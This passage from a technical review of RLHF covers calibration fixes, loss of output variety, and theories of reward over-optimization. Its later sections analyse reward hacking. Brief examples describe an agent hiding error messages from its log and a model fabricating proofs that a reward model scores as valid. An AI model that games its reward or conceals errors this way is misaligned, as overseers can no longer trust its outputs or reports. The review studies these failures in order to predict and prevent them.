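However, a single temperature can't fully undo reward training, because reward training adds to the log-odds of an answer while temperature scaling divides them. In the earlier example, T = 5.9 turns the inflated 92% back into 60%. But if the model had started at 90%, the same reward gap would have raised its confidence to 98.5%, and the right correction would be T = 1.9. Temperature scaling also can't restore the order of the answers when reward training has made the worse one more likely. If the learned reward had favored the 40% answer by the same gap,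 the model would give that answer 83% of the time, and no temperature would make the better answer more likely again.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues compared temperature scaling with further SFT on 3,000 exam questions and their correct answers. Three of the four models had been through DPO. These are the results on new questions from the same exams:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before → after fine-tuning |
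|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Fine-tuning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than temperature scaling did, and it also raised accuracy without much change in helpfulness scores. But its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. On a different exam, temperature scaling was slightly better for two of the four models. On the original exams, temperature scaling was better for all four by a stricter measure that checks the probability of every option, not just the top one. The success of fine-tuning also doesn't confirm that preference collapse caused the poor calibration, since training on correct answers should improve calibration whatever the cause.

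Also training on the text of the questions raised accuracy much more, to 83% for Llama, but left its ECE at 9.0. Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain this with a theory in which perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. The definition of ECE doesn't impose such a limit, because a model could keep all its answers and report the share that are right as its confidence in each one. If such a limit exists, it comes from what training can find.

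Sahoo tried a more flexible variant of temperature scaling, which can also change how the options rank. Fitted on 200 questions, it cut the ECE of the sycophancy-trained model from 10.7 to 4.2 points and raised accuracy by 3 points. The starting model had an ECE of 6.0 points after the same correction.

Models are biased toward their own answers, so users can get better-calibrated confidence scores by presenting a model's answer as their own before asking for the score. This lowered ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average. It requires an extra query but doesn't reduce accuracy, since the answer doesn't change.

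### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also change the reward. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without correct answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other removes the confidence score s (from 0 to 1) before scoring the response, and then calculates

new reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average of r) × (s − 0.5)

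A response that scores 1 point above average gains another point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. For below-average responses, the incentive is reversed. With Llama-3-8B answering directly, the second method lowered ECE on all six datasets compared with ordinary PPO, in one case from 17.3 to 4.6 points. Changes in accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +1.8 points. But the formula always gives the highest reward for a confidence of either 0 or 1, and it treats a high learned reward as if it meant a correct answer.

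When answers can be checked, developers can use a scoring rule that gives the model its best average score for stating its confidence honestly. RLCR, one such method, subtracts from the score the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. With the absolute difference, the penalties would be 0.48 and 0.40, so the model would score better by overstating its confidence.

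Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in one reward costs accuracy. More confident responses are more often right, so a penalty that makes an overconfident model produce fewer of them also removes correct answers. Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence statement only for matching a blend of the response's own result and the success rate across eight attempts. They compared it with RLCR and with CCGSPG, which adjusts GRPO using token probabilities:

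| Method | Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 24.8 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| CCGSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 23.0 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 12.8 |

RLCR seems to lower accuracy by 3.9 points, but only by 0.9 points compared with the GRPO results that also used stated confidence. The drop was larger on some tests, including 7.2 points on one mathematics competition. DCPO avoided this drop on average, though Ma and colleagues tested all the methods on a single 8B model.

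These rewards can only reinforce confidence statements that the model sometimes makes. If it nearly always claims to be at least 95% sure, training can rarely reward a lower figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning to state a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks with several reinforcement learning methods.

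## Loss of variety

When a model concentrates probability on a few responses, it becomes overconfident and also repeats itself on open-ended requests. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, which is the most likely response.

### Three kinds of variety

- Within a prompt, a model has variety if it answers the same request in different ways.
- Across prompts, it has variety if its answers to different requests differ in more than topic, for example in style or structure.
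- Across models, there is variety if different models answer the same request differently.

One kind of variety can disappear while the others remain. If ten models each produce only one joke, but a different one, no model varies its answers to the prompt, yet someone who asks all ten gets ten jokes. If all ten models produce the same ten jokes, each model's answers vary, but their users still get only ten jokes between them.

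For short answers, a simple measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses are the same. Another is entropy, the average of −log(probability). Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of responses, which is 4 for a model that picks evenly among four answers. Long texts almost never match word for word, so researchers compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing, and 1 minus the similarity serves as a distance.

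None of these measures separates good variety from bad. Suppose a base model solves a problem half the time and otherwise gives assorted wrong answers. Training it to always be right would remove nearly all the variety without losing anything of value. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones in 7B Olmo 3 models. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the embedding distance among all 16 responses to a prompt, and among only the correct ones. If the first distance falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, 60% of the loss is real narrowing. They found that this share was 83% for instructions about format and 57–64% for mathematics. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the variety lost there was mistakes.

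Narrowing among correct answers matters little to a person who wants one good answer, but more to someone who wants twenty ideas or uses a model to simulate a population. It also makes repeated sampling less useful. On grade-school math problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final reasoning model's by only 0.4. But the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve.

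### How optimization pressure changes entropy

For the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, we can work out exactly when variety falls. The log-probability of a response y at pressure β is

log π_β(y) = log π₀(y) + β × r(y) − log Z

where π₀ is the base policy. Entropy is the average of −log π_β. By the covariance rule, the average of any fixed quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r. Here the quantity itself also changes with β, at a rate of −(r − average r), but this averages to zero and adds nothing. So the slope of entropy is −Cov_β(r, log π_β). Substituting the first equation, and dropping log Z because it is the same for every response, gives

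slope of entropy = −Cov_β(r, log π₀) − β × Var_β(r)

with both terms calculated under the current policy.

At β = 0 only the first term remains, so weak pressure reduces variety if the responses that earn more reward tend to be the ones the base policy already favored. The second term can never raise entropy, and it doesn't depend on any preference for typical responses. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the base policy and have rewards of 0 and 1, the covariance is zero throughout, but the effective number of responses falls from 2 to 1.79 at β = 1 and 1.44 at β = 2.

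Training can also increase variety for a while. Suppose the base policy gives a common response 90% of the time and a rarer one 10% of the time, and raters prefer the rarer one by 1 point of reward. The effective number of responses rises from 1.38 to 2 at β = 2.2, where the two responses are equally likely. Beyond that, the originally rare response becomes the more likely one, and the effective number falls to 1.24 by β = 5.

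A reward that scores responses one at a time can increase a model's variety if it favors rare responses. This is an exception to the argument in *The Steering Budget* (Rajendran, 2026) that tuning a model one output at a time can only reduce variety, because variety is a property of the whole collection of outputs. Rajendran's claim does hold in the limit, since enough optimization for any fixed reward leaves only the highest-scoring responses.

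### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to take in. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that raters therefore prefer the more familiar of two equally good responses, and that this typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by the average log-probability per token that a base model assigned it. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. A response's chance of being rated the more helpful of the pair was 17 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on the base model, when the difference between its typicality and the other response's was one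 standard deviation above the mean rather than one below.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict, so part of this effect could be good judgment. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, where the preferred response was the more probable one about 54–62% of the time. They didn't match those responses for correctness, and one of the datasets was labeled by GPT-4 rather than people.

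To see what the bias would do in training, they write the learned reward as

r(y) = true value of y + α × log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the ideal solution gives

new probability of y ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true value of y)

(Zhang and colleagues use β for the inverse, so their power is 1 + α/β.) If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then simply raises their base probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 10, the power is 3:

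| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Cubed | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.008 | |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.9 |

Preference collapse exaggerates a majority's real preference, but here A takes over without being any better than B or C.

The HelpSteer estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, which makes the power 1.06 instead of 6.7 at β = 10. Total log-probabilities of long responses can differ by dozens of nats, so a power of 1.06 still noticeably favors typical responses. But the HelpSteer result doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to cause a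 collapse like the one in the table.

### When variety falls during training

Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), an early study of the trade-off, found that RLHF models handled inputs unlike their training data better than SFT models did, but gave less varied responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) recounts that the study found this loss in summarization, both among responses to the same prompt and across different prompts, but not in instruction following.

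Later studies measured open models after each stage. Zhang and colleagues asked the 70B Tülu 3 models to continue poems, and Karouzos and colleagues tested two lines of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table gives the share of the base model's embedding distance that remained:

| | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 46% | 24% | shown only in a chart |
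| Olmo 3 7B Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In all three, SFT removed more variety than DPO. Typicality bias in preference comparisons can't explain the variety lost in SFT, unless the models that wrote the SFT responses had acquired that bias from their own preference training. The variety lost in DPO isn't clear evidence about human raters, because AI judges and heuristics produced the comparisons for these models. A direct test would be to train the same SFT model on human labels with and without the typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the reward model to future work.

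The source of the SFT responses seems to matter. Two related models wrote the examples for Olmo 3 Think, which lost 62% of its variety at that stage. The Instruct line, which started from this narrowed model and trained on responses from a broader set of sources, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues advise against training a model to imitate only one or two others when variety matters, but acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may have contributed to the recovery.

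Most of the variety the models lost was in meaning. On a set of story prompts, the embedding distance between stories was 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 for Olmo 3 Think, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories also got better, and GPT-4.1-mini preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Models trained only on automatically checked rewards, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. But their stories were no better than the base model's, and they solved only 50–61% of the grade-school math problems.

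### Do different models say the same thing?

Switching between assistants won't restore variety if they have all narrowed in the same direction. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's responses was above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

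As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request can be expected to exceed that, because they share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% were above 0.8. Among all the original study's same-request pairs, 61% were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison suggests.

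The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 responses from 43 models in the original study. A river appeared in 90% of them, and weaving, one of dozens of rare comparisons, appeared in 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried with newer models.

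We don't know whether people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the models with their base versions, so the similarity between models could come from human feedback, shared pretraining text, or training on one another's output.

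In their other experiment, which bears more directly on feedback, they collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The scores correlated less with the human averages among responses of similar quality. Some drop is inevitable, since any correlation weakens when the real differences are small. But if a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses, the variance term in the entropy formula is positive, and strong optimization pressure will make the output less varied for no benefit.

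### Images in the same glossy style

The loss of variety across prompts is especially clear in image generators. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied generators optimized against HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. When a prompt asked for minimalism, an oily, overworked image still scored high, though a human rater scored it low. Training on such scores pushes images toward one style, whatever the user asked for.

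An image generator can lose variety even on prompts that explicitly request it. Chen and colleagues built a test of 3,200 prompts that name particular identities, art styles, layouts or lighting, to see whether the images differ as requested. The test avoids a weakness of vague prompts, for which more variety isn't necessarily what the user wanted.

They also noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward model's score for a glossy image. Their remedy, D²-Align, automates this adjustment. It learns a shift in the reward model's representation of the prompt while keeping the generator fixed, then trains the generator on the shifted reward. They report that it improved both variety and human preference compared with earlier methods. A KL penalty can also preserve variety, but they criticize it because it needs careful tuning and leaves the bias in place.

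### Models can also be too varied

More variety isn't always better, since a model that simulates voters should disagree with itself only as often as voters disagree with one another. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

R = model's collision probability / people's collision probability

If people split 50–50 on a question, two of them agree half the time. If a model's answers split 90–10, two of them match 82% of the time, so R, the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate, is 1.64. An R above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and an R below 1 means they vary too much.

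They tested four instruction-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were too uniform but the two Qwen models were too varied. The four ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of the extra variety may have come from wrong programs, because the models' programs only had to parse as Python, while the human programs had all passed the problems' tests.

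Fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, every model was within 10% of the human level after roughly 3,000 examples. Small amounts of data could first move a ratio further from 1, and one model that had started near 1 rose to 2.22. These results show that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model narrow. The training was ordinary SFT, so they aren't evidence that preference training makes models too varied.

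A ratio R of 1 doesn't guarantee the right answers. If 70% of people prefer tea and a model picks coffee 70% of the time, R is still 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far variety can move:

difference in collision probability ≤ √(KL divergence)

The paper applies the bound to the divergence between a human population and a model, but it holds for any two distributions, including a base policy and the same model after RLHF. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, training can change the collision probability by at most 0.1. At 1 nat or more, the bound no longer limits the change, and best-of-16 sampling reaches about 1.8 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects variety only when it keeps the model very close to the base policy.

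### Remedies that keep the quality

Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning model from reasoning before it answered, which restored almost no variety and cut accuracy by up to 32 points. They conclude that changes made when a model is used can't fix the loss of variety by themselves, but this was the only such change they tested.

Changing the request works better. Verbalized sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, asks for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A collapsed model gives the most likely reply to any prompt, but the most likely reply to this one is itself a varied list. On the poem task, the method kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

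| | One response per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities also helped little on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked to list them all, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

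Both kinds of list lowered the quality of creative writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less in larger models. Asking the model to think step by step before listing its responses raised quality in the larger models and gave even more variety.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the added variety was useful. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition math questions with each kind of prompt, then trained three small models on the questions and another model's solutions. The small models' average accuracy on three math tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, and rose to 34.3% with questions from lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. This is better evidence than a diversity score alone, because neither repetitive questions nor varied but useless ones would have helped the small models much.

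Rewording a request can also increase variety, although evidence on how it affects quality is missing. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the responses' embeddings vary in, rose by 66% within each model and 175% across all the responses together. Among responses that a labeling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more of the responses couldn't be classified. Providers could add such instructions automatically, so users wouldn't have to know about them.

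Banning the most common choices is less effective, as Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) show in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Language models give a few names, such as Elara and Elias, to a large share of their characters. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models repeatedly used a different set of names, and the share of their names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half.

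Their own method has a model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program picks one set, with

chance of a set ∝ stated probability × exp(−λ × how common its names are)

This has the same form as the ideal solution for RLHF, but with a reward for being uncommon. The program updates its counts after every story, so no other name can become overused. Across 20 models and four languages, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Asking for the names separately, with probabilities, achieved most of that reduction even without the counts. The names stayed nearly as natural as before, judging by the registries. The method needs one more model call than filling in the blanks, and it doesn't make plots less repetitive.

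## Can one account predict when feedback hurts?

Researchers have proposed several theories that each cover many of these failures. To help a developer, a theory must use measurable quantities to predict, before training, which property will get worse, at what optimization pressure and by how much. The prediction must also be falsifiable, because a theory that fits every result afterward doesn't help the developer decide which training runs to cancel.

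The simplest candidate for a predictor is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test wasn't always the best one to train against. Which judge was better also depended on when training stopped. One model trained against a specially trained judge reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a model trained against an off-the-shelf judge of the same size was at 542.

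### Four ways a measure can fail

The most familiar explanation is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control or maximize it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four effects that go by this name:

- The regressional effect comes from noise and is the winner's curse under another name.
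- The extremal effect appears when optimization reaches responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the old link between score and quality no longer holds.
- The causal effect comes from changing the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher simply alters the grades. An agent that hides error messages from its log does something similar.
- The adversarial effect needs another party with goals of its own, such as a company that tunes its models for a public leaderboard.

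The regressional effect does support a prediction. If true values and errors are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues' rule implies that noise alone never lowers true value, so any fall must have another cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. The tail is well defined, but a few thousand ordinary responses provide little information about errors that occur once in a million.

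The extremal effect is harder to forecast. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true value of x − 0.1x², and raters saw only answers of up to 200 words. Within that range, the straight line 0.8x is never off by more than 0.1, so a reward model could easily learn it. But true value peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000, where the line predicts 8. Noisy comparisons of short answers would barely show whether the peak is at 500 words or 5,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the more general point that this effect involves a sharp change in behavior, often with little warning.

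The four effects often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and knowing their names doesn't help a developer predict which one will occur. The names are more useful for diagnosis. For example, more labels reduce noise, but only labels on long answers would reveal the peak.

### Almost every reward is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimizing a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call a learned reward and a true value hackable if some policy has a higher average reward than another but a lower average true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the two are unhackable, and raising the average reward can never lower the average true value.

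Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the safe case depends on ruling out random policies. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom, while another cleans all three rooms on 90% of days and nothing on the rest. The first earns more reward on average (2 versus 1.8), but the second is worth more to the owner (2.7 versus 2). A language model's policy is random in the same way.

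Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that differs from true value can nearly always be hacked. If the available policies include every small adjustment of the probabilities around some policy, an unhackable reward must either rank all policies exactly as true value does or be constant. For responses to a single prompt, this is because average reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards. Unless true value is a positive multiple of the reward plus a constant, some small shift in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds for policies with nearly the highest reward, because those can be adjusted too. Non-trivial unhackable rewards always exist for a finite list of policies, but RLHF doesn't choose from a finite list.

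This result is far too pessimistic as a forecast. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 2 and 3 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so the reward model ranks them perfectly. Switching from always giving the middle response to giving the best one 40% of the time and the worst one 60% raises the average reward from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the average true value from 2 to 1.2, so the reward is hackable. But when two quantities rank responses in the same order, their covariance can't be negative under any policy, so by the covariance rule the ideal solution of RLHF never lowers true value here. Best-of-N can't lower it either, because it uses only the order of the rewards.

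Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward often does no harm. They suggest that later work should consider which policies training is likely to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues partly did this by considering only whether the optimized policy does worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes their definition as less strict.

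### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do predict a fall, but from stronger assumptions. They assume that a person values several attributes of the world and that a robot optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. They also assume that more of any attribute is always better but uses up more of a limited resource.

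They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. It then maximizes revenue plus engagement, keeping the sum of squares at 100 and the two attributes within each pair equal. Utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

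Here the loss is limited because neither attribute can go below zero. The theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. It requires that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Under those conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

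The model can also be used to find the turning point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resource needed for that increase. In the example, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so shifting resources toward revenue and engagement helps until all four sensitivities are equal. But to calculate the sensitivity of well-being, the designer must already know that it matters and how much, which is the information missing from the objective.

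The resource assumption is also doubtful for language models. A response has limited space, so detail can crowd out brevity, but truthfulness and politeness need not compete. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, they recovered much of the lost translation skill and barely changed labelers' preferences. If the two drew on one tightly limited resource, recovering the skill should have made labelers like the responses noticeably less. Mixing in pretraining text is closer to one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze, holding the omitted attributes steady. Their other remedy, updating the objective regularly, resembles collecting fresh labels. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

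### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The broadest recent proposal is the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It attributes reward hacking to three forces. Training compresses complicated human values into a simple score, so different behaviors can receive the same score. Optimization then pushes the model toward behavior that the score overrates. Finally, the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, often preserving shared blind spots. The survey uses these forces to explain padding, sycophancy, invented reasoning and over-optimization.

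It is hard to find a result that this account would rule out, because every reward model compresses and every training run optimizes. The survey calls over-optimization a "structural guarantee", which would rule out steady gain, but Gui and colleagues found no visible loss in 59 of 65 combinations of reward model and task. A defender could reply that the loss would have appeared under more optimization pressure, but no experiment could test this without a stated level of pressure. The survey also cites Khalaf and colleagues for the claim that true value inevitably rises and then falls, but their own analysis includes steady gain as one of four cases.

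Wahi, who builds on the hypothesis, points out that compression doesn't prove that hacking must occur, since a single score can rank responses perfectly. Even when compression does lose information, training can help or do harm. Suppose a model asked for a proof gives a valid one 1% of the time, a fabricated one 9% of the time, and otherwise admits failure. The reward model gives both kinds of proof a 1 and admissions a 0. Strong optimization removes the admissions but keeps the nine-to-one ratio of fabricated to valid proofs, so 90% of responses are fabricated. If a valid proof has a true value of 1 and an admission 0, training does harm whenever the value of a fabricated proof is below −0.11. If the model had started with 9% valid proofs and 1% fabricated ones, the same reward model would do harm only if that value were below −9, so the effect of the same compression depends on the base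 policy.

The third force only partly fits the evidence. Wang, Tian and colleagues themselves cite work in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimization, although each round helped less than the last. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would need to measure how much a reward model compresses and use that measurement to predict where true value peaks.

### A test of the covariance rule

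The covariance rule predicts that a little training strengthens any trait that correlates with high learned reward among responses to the same prompt. It is the only candidate account that gives a numerical prediction before training starts. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of the rule so far.

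They edited a reward model to change how much it favored four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. They started from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each already trained against the original reward model. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from every version, then calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. After fixing all the forecasts, they began 54 runs, training each version for another 200 steps with each of eight edited reward models and a placebo that was retrained the same way without changing what it favored.

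For 20 of the 24 changes analyzed, the covariance forecast gave the same direction for all six starting models, and all 20 directions were right. These directions were fairly easy to predict, since raising the reward for headers, for example, should produce more headers. A rival forecast, which added up the separate reward for each feature, also got all 20 right. The covariance forecast was better at predicting the sizes of the changes. It explained 82% of the standardized change in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the rival.

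Adding up separate rewards fails partly because each feature's effect on a reward model's score depends on the other features. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49. The covariance includes this interaction because it uses scores for whole responses.

The 82% figure has two limits. First, Wang, Zhang and colleagues fitted the scale of the response after the runs, so the forecast covered only relative sizes. With that scale kept fixed, the forecast still explained 66% when applied to three real upgrades of a reward model. Second, under a rule set in advance, they left out two of the eight edits because output length ran out of control and 30–48% of outputs hit the length limit, which are the failures a developer would most want a warning about.

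Quality was harder to forecast. The experiments used scores from two stronger reward models, rather than human judgments, as a stand-in for true value. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance ranked the edits almost correctly by how much they widened the gap between learned reward and this stand-in, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed, although the real upgrades kept their order. The slope formula would lead us to expect this, since it depends on the covariance under the current policy. Measuring the covariance again partway through training showed that some of the incentives had grown or changed sign.

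In the experiment, the initial response didn't depend on the KL penalty coefficient β, and the later response leveled off at about half of what the ideal solution implies. Early in a run, the learning rate and the number of steps therefore indicate pressure better than β does.

Wahi gives a limit on the size of the damage that requires no forecast of direction. If the reward model's errors all lie within a range of width M, then

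change in (average learned reward − average true value) ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2)

With M = 1, the gap can grow by at most 0.1 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At the 3.2 nats of best-of-64, the bound is 1.26, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of errors. Distance from the base is also a poor way to rank policies by danger. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely responses, one of them overrated. A policy 0.28 nats from the base has a smaller gap than one only 0.013 nats away, because the nearer policy moved toward the overrated response.

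### What a small checked sample can show

The covariance rule can forecast true value only if someone knows the true value of some responses, and the feedback was meant to supply that knowledge. The solution is to have people check a small sample much more carefully than raters could check the whole dataset. The checkers need whatever the raters lacked, such as the source passage, the program's files or more time. If they share the raters' bias, the covariance will look reassuring whether or not the training is safe.

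The sample can be fairly small when the relationship is strong. For an 80% chance of detecting the sign of a correlation ρ at the usual 5% significance level, you need about (2.8/ρ)² independent observations, which is 196 for a correlation of 0.2 and 784 for 0.1. Four responses to a prompt provide only three independent observations, because each response is compared with the average for that prompt. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 therefore takes about 66 prompts and 264 careful judgments, or more if the covariance varies a lot between prompts.

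If the forecast holds for only 30 steps, a 200-step run needs seven such checks, or about 1,850 judgments. That would be a large addition, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues' original reward model was trained on only 3,000 comparisons.

A small random sample can also miss the rare responses that matter most under high optimization pressure. Pooling many prompts helps if the same fault recurs across them, as excessive formatting does, but not if each prompt produces a different fault.

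Checking the responses that training would favor takes fewer judgments than checking random ones. In the earlier example, where the model gives a persuasive but wrong response 1% of the time, a checker would have to judge 299 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing it. Best-of-64 returns that response 47% of the time, so judging five best-of-64 winners gives a 96% chance. The model still generates about 320 responses, but the reward model narrows them to the five that the checker judges. Twenty judgments each at N = 1, 6 and 64 would usually reveal the rise and fall in that example, but they wouldn't reveal a small loss. Detecting a drop of 5 percentage points from around 50% takes about 1,600 judgments at each value of N.

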